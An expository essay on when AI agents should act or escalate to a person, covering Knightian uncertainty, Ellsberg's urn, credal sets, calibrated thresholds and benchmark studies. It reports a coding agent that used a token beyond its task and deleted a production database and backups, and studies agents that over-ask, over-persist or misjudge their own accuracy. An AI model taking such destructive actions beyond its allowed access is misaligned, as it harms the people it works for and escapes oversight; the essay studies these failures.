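# Escalation triggers for AI agents when probabilities cannot be assigned

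## What an escalation trigger is, and when probabilities run out

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's internal systems. At each step it can act or escalate, which means handing the decision to a person. An escalation trigger is a rule, set in advance, for when the agent must escalate. The agent faces this choice even when nobody has designed a trigger. As DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?*, every tool call or committed change is implicitly a decision not to ask.

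*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical trigger. The agent escalates if its estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Only the first condition needs a probability, but most steps are cheap and reversible, so escalation usually depends on that condition. This is a problem when the agent has no meaningful probability estimate.

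### Acting too soon and asking too often

A trigger can fail by letting the agent act when it should have asked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. The agent used an access token meant for managing domain names that also carried authority over the live system. In about nine seconds, it deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and every volume-level backup. No supervisor could have stepped in that quickly, so anything meant to stop the agent had to be in place beforehand.

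The opposite error is asking unnecessarily. It rarely makes the news because it only wastes time, but *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) treats the two errors as equally serious, since using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Unnecessary questions can also waste other agents' time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention, so the best time for one to ask depends on what the others are waiting for.

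The same agents can make both errors. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, and in some tasks the user leaves requirements unstated. These omissions are concentrated in information-finding tasks, yet only two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of those cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, 23% concerned no requirement at all, and 53% concerned one the user had already stated, though some of these may have been reasonable requests for confirmation.

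*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) names the two errors for coding agents that run into a fault in their environment during a repair. "Over-persistence" is continuing after the evidence already shows that they are blocked, sometimes to the point of making unsafe requests. "Premature handoff" is giving up before the evidence shows this, or while a valid repair is still possible.

Handing a case to a person doesn't always fix the problem, either. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human workers could make up for the agent's technical limits, but the chats they took over ran 40.8% longer than comparable chats that people had handled from the start. Takeovers helped much less once the customer had become upset. The drawbacks of escalation can therefore depend on what has gone wrong and how late the person steps in.

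### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Whether a probability threshold balances these errors sensibly depends on where the probability comes from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probability judgements by their basis. Some rest on calculation, as with a perfect die. Others rest on counting cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a practically constant share of them does, so he can treat the loss as a fixed cost like labour. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has neither basis. He can form an estimate, and even judge how good it is, but too few cases resemble his own for counting to help.

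Knight used "risk" only for measurable cases and "uncertainty" for unmeasurable ones. Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean that the evidence justifies no single probability. A person's trust in his own judgement can be written as a fraction, just as a real probability can, and Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat that trust as a probability. His warning applies with little change to a language model that reports 85% confidence.

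Knight also argued against making too much of the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. In a single decision, he wrote, a person acts on his best estimate whether or not the uncertainty can be measured. He then qualified this, because hardly any decision is truly isolated except one that stakes a whole fortune or a life. The qualification matters here because a trigger is a standing rule for a long run of decisions.

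His other argument more seriously challenges the idea that agents face Knightian uncertainty. When situations are too different to group together, one can group judgements by the person who made them and count how often that person was right. Testing whether a model is calibrated (whether about 80% of the claims it assigns a probability of 80% are true) does much the same thing. This might turn an agent's confidence into a measurable risk, provided the model's track record carries over to situations unlike those tested.

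In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes doubted that every probability has a number. Underwriters at Lloyd's would quote a rate on almost anything, but a quoted rate shows at most that the underwriter thinks the risk lies below it. Keynes cited their rates for the American election of 1912: 60% to insure against a win by Wilson, 30% against Taft and 20% against Roosevelt. These add up to 110%, so a broker who sold equal amounts on all three would clear 10% whoever won, without believing any of the figures. Keynes also held that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and a walker may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

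Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, of which he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that the need to act makes people behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating uncertainty as a matter of degree, with quantifiable risk as the special case.

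An escalation trigger needs a way to tell whether a case allows probabilities to be assigned. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) offers a working test that counts a question as Knightian if a panel of experts cannot construct a defensible base rate for it from the frequency in similar past cases. The paper also puts each question to four language models and drops it if they all give the same substantive answer. An early screening of 36 questions caught five this way. Models trained on similar text may agree for no good reason, but the check is practical for an agent working at night, when no expert panel is available.

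### Ellsberg's urn

Someone who thinks a rational agent always acts on some probability, stated or not, can dismiss both Knight and Keynes. Leonard Savage gave this view its standard form in the 1950s. He argued that a person whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if each event had one definite probability. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that do not fit any such probabilities.

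An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball will be drawn, and four bets are available on the draw.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B and D over C, so both times they pick the bet whose odds they know. Suppose they act on some probability *b* of drawing black, which leaves 2/3 − *b* for yellow. Choosing A over B means that *b* is less than 1/3. Choosing D over C means that 2/3 is greater than 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*), so *b* is greater than 1/3. No value of *b* satisfies both conditions. A dislike of gambling cannot explain the pattern either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, so only the chance of winning can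 matter.

The chooser still has a range of possible probabilities for black. A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability from 0 to 2/3. The lower and upper probabilities of black are the smallest and largest values it has in the set, here 0 and 2/3.

A defender of Savage will say that the usual choices are a mistake, because someone with no reason to favour black over yellow should give each a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent between the options in each pair. Ellsberg replied that the behaviour is deliberate and orderly. He had put such choices to leading decision theorists, and some of them, including Savage, kept to their preferences. This makes carelessness a poor explanation, though it doesn't prove that they were right.

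*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed 154 subjects who each made many investment choices over three outcomes, only one of which had a known probability. The subjects were about as consistent with expected utility (weighing each outcome's value by a single probability) as subjects in a matching experiment who knew all the odds. Yet models with several probability distributions had more room to improve on expected utility when odds were unknown. One such model better described 42.9% of the subjects, while 44.8% behaved more as if they held a single distribution, so human practice will not settle how an agent should decide.

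*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered language models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and one with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. The test included small open models such as Qwen3-4B, so larger ones may differ. It is also unclear whether this preference would make an agent more likely to act or to escalate, since the result of asking a person can be as hard to predict as the result of acting.

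### Deep uncertainty, and four ways to lack a probability

In the urn example, the possible colours are known and everyone agrees that $100 is better than nothing. People who plan reservoirs or climate policy often can't list the possible outcomes or agree on their value. Their term for this situation, deep uncertainty, is broader than Knight's. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of three things: the models that relate the main forces at work, the probability distributions for the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, because a planner whose two experts hold firm but incompatible probabilities is as badly placed as one whose experts admit to having none.

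An agent may lack a usable probability because the situation is unfamiliar. Like Knight's manufacturer, the agent can produce a number, but it has no set of similar cases that anyone could use to check that number.

An agent may also have an incomplete list of outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes Knight's case, where one can list the events but not assign probabilities to them, from what Kay and King call "radical uncertainty", where nobody has thought of some of the relevant events. The PocketOS deletion looks like a mild example of the latter. If the agent mistook the token for a domain-management credential, it probably did not consider the loss of the production database, and estimating the probabilities of other outcomes more carefully would not have helped.

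An unclear goal causes a different problem, because an agent can't estimate its probability of being right without a standard for what counts as right. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* withholds information that a task requires and measures whether agents notice. Tools such as Claude Code already let agents ask their users questions, but agents rarely do so at the right time. An agent's confidence that its code matches its interpretation of a request is not evidence that the interpretation is correct.

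Finally, the agent may be unsure which model of the world applies. Suppose error messages point to a full disk while traffic graphs point to an attack. Each diagnosis implies a different probability that a given repair will work, and the data don't determine how to weight the two. Keynes's walker had the same difficulty when the barometer was high but the clouds were black.

### The outage example

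One small example is enough to compare the methods. An agent monitors an online service at night. The service fails, and the agent can either apply a fix that has worked before or page the on-call engineer. The fault may be a known one, which the fix repairs, or an unfamiliar one, which the fix makes worse. Each of these possibilities is a scenario, meaning one fully specified way the world might be, with no probability attached. The losses below are in arbitrary units that combine downtime and the engineer's effort.

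| | Known fault | Unfamiliar fault |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the fix | 0 | 60 |
| Page the engineer | 40 | 50 |

Neither option has the lower loss in both columns. Paging has a loss of 40 even when the fault is trivial, and more when the fault is unfamiliar, because the engineer then needs longer to find it. (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give escalation the same loss in every case, which is simpler but leaves out this difference.) The regret of an option is its loss minus the loss from the option that would have been best in the scenario that occurred. Paging for a known fault therefore has a regret of 40, and applying the fix to an unfamiliar one has a regret of 10. In this example, paging needlessly is the worse error, which many people would not expect in an outage.

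The following sections apply each method to this table. The table makes them all look somewhat better than they are, because it assumes a complete list of scenarios and losses that everyone accepts. It therefore leaves out the problems of missing outcomes and unclear goals.

There are four competing views on when the agent should escalate. In the first, the calibrated threshold, the agent forms a single probability, matches it to observed frequencies as closely as testing allows, and escalates when it is too low. In the second, the agent keeps a set of probabilities, called a credal set, and escalates when different probabilities in the set make different actions best. In the third, robustness, which many planners and users of info-gap theory favour, the agent checks how wide a range of scenarios or errors an action can withstand while still meeting a stated minimum of performance, and escalates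 when that range is too narrow. In the fourth, the agent compares the worst loss or largest regret of each option across the scenarios, and escalates when the figure for paging a human is lower.

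## The case for a calibrated probability threshold

The usual trigger needs one probability and two costs. Let *c* be the cost of asking a person, *w* the cost of a wrong action, and *p* the agent's probability of being right. Escalating costs *c* whatever the truth turns out to be. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and *w* if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*w*. The agent should act only if this is no more than *c*, which means

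*p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*w*

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If an error is fifty times as bad, the threshold rises to 98%. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of risking a wrong classification.

The rule is appealing partly because the threshold follows from the two costs, so the designer doesn't have to choose a level of caution. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent is calibrated, and that a constant bias in the agent's probabilities raises that cost. An agent whose probabilities are all 10 points too high in effect uses a threshold 10 points too low.

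Their formula also implies that a small bias adds little loss, so rough probabilities are good enough for a threshold. Suppose the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking a question, and the agent is overconfident by 10 points. It then acts when it should ask in cases where its true chance of being right is between 65% and 75%. At 65%, the expected loss from acting is 1.4 times the loss from asking, and near 75% the two are almost equal. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the bias raises the average loss per case by only about 2% of the loss from a question. The added loss grows with the square of the bias, so a 30-point bias adds nine times as much, and probabilities that far off are not good enough for a threshold.

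In the outage example, the loss from paging depends on the fault, so the formula changes slightly. Let *q* be the probability that the fault is a known one. Applying the fix has an expected loss of 60(1 − *q*), and paging has an expected loss of 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 − 10*q*. The fix is better when *q* is above 0.2. At *q* = 0.5, the fix has an expected loss of 30 and paging has an expected loss of 45.

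The threshold is this low because the regret from paging needlessly is four times the regret from wrongly applying the fix. A designer who overlooked the variation and counted every page as 40 would set the threshold at one third and wake the engineer too often. The agent doesn't need to know *q* precisely, because any estimate from 0.25 to 0.95 leads to the same action.

### Why the agent should have a single probability

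An agent could hold beliefs less precise than a single probability, such as a credal set (a set of probability distributions). Defenders of single probabilities reply that less precise beliefs lead to inconsistent choices.

Under the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms, an outcome shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. If the company will lose a particular customer because of the outage whatever the agent does, that loss is no reason to page or not to page. The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem violate this principle. Bets C and D are A and B with $100 added if the ball is yellow, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Even if people violate the principle deliberately, a defender of Savage sees no reason to build an agent that copies them.

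Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave a different argument, based on sure losses. Someone who bought equal cover on all three candidates of 1912, at the Lloyd's rates that Keynes quoted, would lose money whoever won. Anyone willing to both buy and sell at the same prices can avoid such losses only if those prices obey the laws of probability. But this doesn't show that everyone must be willing to buy and sell at the same prices. An underwriter who sells a dollar's worth of cover for 60 cents and would buy it only at 40 can avoid a sure loss without assigning the event a single probability.

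The philosopher Adam Elga tried to close this gap in 2010. He imagined two bets on the same uncertain claim, offered one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability for the claim will want at least one of the bets. Someone whose probabilities range from 10% to 80% may see reason to refuse both, and so give up a guaranteed $5.

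The same thing can happen with an escalation trigger. Suppose one cause, either a full disk or an attack, has brought down two services. Repairing the first service costs nothing if the disk is full and 50 if there is an attack. Repairing the second costs 50 if the disk is full and nothing if there is an attack. Escalating costs 30 for each service, because different engineers look after them. If the agent's probabilities for a full disk range from 10% to 80%, each repair has a lower expected cost than escalating at some of those probabilities and a higher one at others. An agent that escalates whenever this happens will escalate twice, at a total cost of 60, even though making both repairs would cost 50 whichever cause is the real one.

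An obvious answer is to consider the two cases together. Elga objected that the agent's second choice would then depend on whether it had refused the first bet, even though refusing it changed neither the odds nor the payoffs of the second. This is a problem for a rule that treats cases one at a time. It is less clear how much this would matter in practice, since an agent may rarely face two decisions that offset each other so closely.

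Anyone who favors single probabilities must also handle doubt about the probability itself, and the standard method is to average. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of a known fault is either 0.1 or 0.7 and finds these equally plausible. Its probability is then 0.4, and it applies the fix. Averaging discards nothing relevant to this choice, because each option's expected loss is a straight-line function of *q*, so the average loss over the two values equals the loss at their average.

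The doubt still matters if the agent can find out more before it acts. If it learned that the chance was 0.1, it would page instead and save 5 units on average. It would learn this half the time, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to 2.5 units. An agent that was sure the chance was 0.4 would gain nothing from the same test. The same probability can therefore lead to different behaviour in well-understood and poorly understood cases, provided the agent keeps track of how it arrived at the number.

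The weakness here is that if the agent has no evidence for a single probability, it may also have no evidence for calling the two values equally plausible and weighting them that way. The agent must still do something, and by applying the fix it acts as if *q* were above 0.2, even if it never states a number. This is the usual reply to the objection, but it doesn't show that the evidence supports a number above 0.2. The objection is much weaker, however, if people or machines can put useful probabilities on events with no obvious precedent.

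### Forecasts of one-off events

Forecasting tournaments test this by scoring each forecaster over many questions about particular elections, company decisions and conflicts, few of which have a large set of similar past cases. Knight similarly suggested grouping judgements by the person who made them.

AI systems now do well in these tournaments. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal tournament, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). A separate Metaculus contest compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter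 of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points means that the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a gap of 0.26 points means about a quarter of one percent less. The score penalises false confidence heavily, so a badly calibrated forecaster would struggle to do well. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, and not every bot produces good probabilities. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, much worse than the best ten.

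The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers a different test, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above their median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern novel events. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from those. Entrants can also see the current market price on the prediction-market questions, so a system can score well by staying close to it.

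These results count against the view that a probability for a one-off event is always meaningless, but they are less helpful for an agent deciding whether to escalate. In a tournament, someone else has already worded the question, listed the possible answers and decided how to judge them. An agent in an outage may have to do all of this itself. Cassi's system also breaks each question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, whereas an agent in the middle of a task usually does none of this before its next command.

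In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions and asks how far this success extends to other kinds. One example is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. An escalation decision depends on this kind of forecast, because the agent must predict what will happen if it applies the fix. A good record of predicting events the forecaster does not influence may not carry over to predicting the effects of its own actions.

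### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule assumes that a person always answers correctly and assigns a fixed penalty to each case passed to them. But people also make mistakes, often on different cases from the machine. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed in 2018, takes this into account. It trains a model both to make predictions and to decide which cases to defer to an expert (Montreuil, 2026, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*).

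Let *h* be the probability that the expert is right about this case. The expected loss is *c* + (1 − *h*)*w* from deferring and (1 − *p*)*w* from acting, so the model should defer when *h* − *p* is greater than *c*/*w*. If the expert is always right, *h* is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule.

Suppose an error is ten times as bad as asking an expert an unnecessary question. A model should keep a case if it is 60% likely to be right and the expert only 65%, but defer if it is 85% likely to be right and the expert 99%. A model using Chow's threshold of 90% would send both cases to the expert and waste the first question. Accounting for the expert's accuracy could matter in customer service, where human takeovers in the Alibaba experiment helped much less once the customer was upset.

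Learning to defer needs past cases to learn where the model and the expert each make mistakes. Montreuil notes that current versions perform worse when new cases differ from the training data or when an attacker manipulates the inputs. For example, an attacker might send cases to a weaker expert or overload the human experts. The method therefore improves on a fixed threshold for familiar work but does little for an agent facing something new.

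The person who assigns work to an agent also has to decide how far to trust it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, assume that this person assigns a single probability to everything, including what the agent believes. According to a theorem they take from Dorst and colleagues, a person who wants the same things as the agent should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if they have "total trust" in it. This means that whenever the person learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the person also expects it to be at least *t*. Total trust is a very demanding condition related to calibration, and Herrmann and colleagues think it is rarely met.

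Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires much less. In one of their examples, the agent gives rain a 60% probability when it is certain to rain and a 40% probability when it is certain to stay dry. The agent is badly underconfident, but a person who would otherwise put the chance of rain at 50% does at least as well by letting the agent decide any bet on rain as by deciding alone. A designer can therefore have good reason to use a probability threshold for one kind of task without trusting the agent's probabilities in general.

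### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence without assuming that it is calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. The paper's system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. To decide which scores are high enough, the researchers collect about 400 example situations and label the right option in each. For each example, they calculate 1 minus the score of the right option, which is large when the model gave that option a low score.

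Suppose the user wants the robot to succeed in 85% of cases. The researchers sort the 400 results from smallest to largest and take the 341st, which is slightly more than 85% of the way up the list. If that value is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 0.3. When only one option remains, the robot carries it out. When more than one remains, it asks a person to choose. With scores of 0.8 for the plastic bowl and 0.1 for the metal one, it would act, and with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 it would ask. (In their experiments, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.)

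At least 85% of the time, the options kept then include the right one, even if the model's scores are poor. In the experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than comparison methods. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, whose scores were biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its 85% target for choosing the right plan, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

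A calibrated threshold can make an agent ask for help often. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm completed 74% of its trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so only 8% of trials ran without help. These are 2023 models, and a current one would presumably need less help, but one still can't tell from a guaranteed success rate how much work the person will have to do.

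The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly and that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. (For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, because each action affects what the robot sees next.) The second assumption causes more trouble under Knightian uncertainty. An agent can collect 400 past outages, but an unfamiliar fault will not be among them. Even if the examples include a few unfamiliar faults, the 85% is an average over all cases. If such faults make up 5% of outages, the agent could get every one of them wrong and still meet its target. The option "not listed here" offers some protection, but only if the model gives it a high enough score when something new happens.

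### Teaching a model to follow the rule

This does not show whether language models behave as a calibrated threshold requires. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, it also received a simple rule drawn from the data and the rule's accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans.

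The researchers varied the stated accuracy to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time. The last column below applies Chow's rule in reverse to show how much worse than a question an error would have to be for that accuracy to be the right threshold.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Error cost that would justify this (question = 1) |
|---|---|---|
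| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A figure over 100% comes from extending the fitted line. It means the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right. These runs included no information about costs, so no threshold was correct. But a company that replaced one model with another could drastically change its escalation policy without meaning to, and neither a model's size nor its family predicts the direction of the change. Several of these models are small and all are dated, so the figures may not apply to current models.

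The researchers then withheld the stated accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. A threshold applies to one case at a time, so errors that cancel out in the average still produce wrong decisions.

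Models made better escalation decisions when told how much worse an error was than a question, especially when they could also reason at length. When an error counted as four times as bad as a question, the right policy was to escalate below a stated accuracy of 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly 64.7% of the time without further help, 75.8% when told this ratio, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62.0% to 78.8% with both changes, but hardly at all with either alone.

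Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the error rate from the stated accuracy, multiply it by the relative cost of an error, and compare the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly in essentially every test, including the film task, which was not in its training. Its one mistake was a case where the two options cost exactly the same.

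Without the stated accuracy, correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic properly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% overstates the trained model's ability, because a model could often be right without knowing anything about the case. The tests used six cost ratios, from 2 to 50. A model that assumed an accuracy of 80% every time would always act at a ratio of 2 and always escalate at 8 or above. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the decision depends on the actual accuracy, the trained model was right only 48–68% of the time. It had learned to use a probability it was given, but not to estimate one itself. Its near-perfect score depended on accuracies drawn from large sets of past cases, a situation Knight would have called risk.

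## The case for sets of probabilities

A language model that makes up an accuracy of 80% could as easily have made up 60% or 90%. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley argued that someone with so little evidence should keep the whole credal set, the set of probabilities consistent with the evidence, rather than choose a single number.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with two coins, following the philosopher James Joyce. One coin is known to be fair, and a hundred tosses have come out about half heads. Nobody has tossed the other, which may be biased either way. Someone who must name a single probability of heads will probably give 50% for both coins, although only the first figure is based on evidence. With credal sets, the first coin gets 50% and the second gets every probability from 0 to 100%.

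Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives. One more head should hardly change the first coin's probability but should change the second's considerably. That is true, but an escalation trigger has to work before the new evidence arrives, when both coins have the same probability.

The argument for escalating rests on the philosopher Mark Kaplan's distinction between being indifferent and being undecided. If an agent were indifferent between applying the fix and paging the engineer, reducing the loss from paging by one unit would make it prefer paging. An agent is undecided if its probabilities range so widely that either option could be much better, and the same reduction would not settle its choice. Unlike an indifferent agent, an undecided one might lose something by picking at random, so it has a reason to hand the decision to someone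 who knows more.

### Four rules for choosing with a set

Suppose the agent in the outage example can say only that *q*, the probability of a known fault, is between 0.1 and 0.9. The expected loss from the fix, 60(1 − *q*), then ranges from 6 to 54, and the expected loss from paging, 50 − 10*q*, ranges from 41 to 49. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main rules for choosing in such a case. The table applies four of them to this range and to a more favourable one.

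| Rule | An option stays open if | *q* from 0.1 to 0.9 | *q* from 0.25 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | its lowest expected loss is no higher than the highest expected loss of any rival | both open | both open |
| Maximality | no single rival has a lower expected loss at every probability in the set | both open | fix |
| E-admissibility | it has the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the set | both open | fix |
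| Worst-case expected loss (Gamma-minimax) | its highest expected loss is the lowest on offer | page | fix |

Interval dominance rules out the fewest options because it compares losses that could never occur together. In the last column, the fix loses up to 45 and paging might lose only 40.5, so it rules out neither. But the fix loses 45 only if *q* is 0.25, and paging loses 40.5 only if *q* is 0.95. Maximality compares the two options at the same value of *q*, and the fix is better by at least 2.5 at every value.

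Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are three. In the earlier example of the full disk or attack, suppose that one service has failed and each cause has its own repair. As before, the right repair has a loss of 0, the wrong one 50 and asking 30, and the probability of a full disk is between 10% and 80%. At every probability in that range, at least one repair has an expected loss of 25 or less, so asking is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality keeps it because neither repair is better than asking across the whole range. The worst-case rule chooses asking, because its loss of 30 is lower than the repairs' highest expected losses of 45 and 40.

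Troffaes supports E-admissibility here with an argument about random choice. An agent that tossed a fair coin to choose between the two repairs would have an expected loss of 25 whatever the cause, which is less than the loss of 30 from asking. Few companies would want an agent to toss a coin over a possible attack, but the calculation still shows that the worst-case rule can make an agent escalate even when escalating doesn't minimise expected loss under any probability in the set.

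The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule its standard justification in 1989 by deriving it from axioms about preference weaker than Savage's. The rule is practical because it nearly always picks one option, even in complete ignorance. The other three rules leave fewer options open as the set of probabilities shrinks, so they show whether the evidence is enough to choose one option. They need a further instruction for when it isn't.

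The worst-case rule can also lead to a much higher expected loss. If *q* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, an agent following the rule pages to avoid an extra expected loss of 5 at one end of the range, even though paging has an expected loss 35 higher than the fix at the other end.

### When a set does better than a threshold

The choice among these rules matters less for a trigger than the table suggests. Take the simpler case in which asking always costs *c* and a wrong action costs *w*. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*)*w*, which is largest when *p*, the probability that the agent is right, takes its lowest value in the set. Call that lower probability *p*₋. Under the worst-case rule, the agent acts only if (1 − *p*₋)*w* is no more than *c*, which means

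*p*₋ ≥ 1 − *c*/*w*

This is Chow's threshold, applied to the lower probability.

An agent that uses one of the other three rules, and escalates whenever the rule leaves the choice open, makes the same decisions except in exact ties. It acts only if acting beats asking at every probability in the set, and this condition is hardest to meet at the lower probability. Much the same holds in the outage example, although the loss from paging varies there and interval dominance is stricter than the other rules. Both losses are highest when *q* is lowest, so the worst-case rule allows the fix only if the lower bound on *q* is at least 0.2.

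Using a set of probabilities can be a complicated way of raising the threshold for acting. If every range reaches 10 points below the agent's best estimate, acting when the lower probability is at least 75% is the same as acting when the estimate is at least 85%. The agent will escalate different cases than it would under a higher threshold only if the ranges differ in width between cases with similar estimates.

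Suppose one fix has worked in 9 of 10 similar outages and another in 90 of 100. Both have a 90% success rate, so no threshold on that rate alone could separate them. But a standard 95% lower confidence bound is about 61% for the first and 84% for the second. With a threshold of 75%, an agent that treats these bounds as lower probabilities would ask before applying the first fix and apply the second without asking.

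Separating the two fixes is useful only if the first really is riskier. A careful user of single probabilities would already adjust for the smaller sample. For example, someone who started by treating all success rates as equally likely would estimate 83% for the first fix and 89% for the second, and apply both. If fixes with the first one's record do work 83% of the time, the agent with the credal set is wasting the engineer's time. The set improves decisions only if its width indicates a risk of error that the best single estimate misses.

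The upper probability has no effect on whether the agent acts, but it can help the engineer who receives the case. If even the upper probability is below the threshold, the agent has good evidence that its fix would be a mistake. If the range includes the threshold, the agent lacks evidence, and the engineer may be able to settle the matter by supplying one fact. But the width of the range doesn't show what kind of evidence the agent lacks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a range as wide as having no witnesses.

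### Keeping the status quo

When a set of probabilities leaves a choice open, it doesn't follow that a human should make the choice. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a more general rule in *Knightian Decision Theory*. He dropped the assumption that people can always rank two options and added inertia, meaning that a person keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. They prefer the alternative only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in their set. Bewley meant this as a rigorous version of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

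The result depends heavily on what counts as the status quo. If paging is the default in the outage example, the agent applies the fix only if every probability in the set favours it, so with *q* between 0.1 and 0.9 it pages. If the company's instructions make the fix the default, the agent pages only if every probability favours paging, so with the same set and losses it applies the fix. Acting is the default for most agents unless the designer changes it, so Bewley's rule works as a cautious trigger only after someone has made asking the default.

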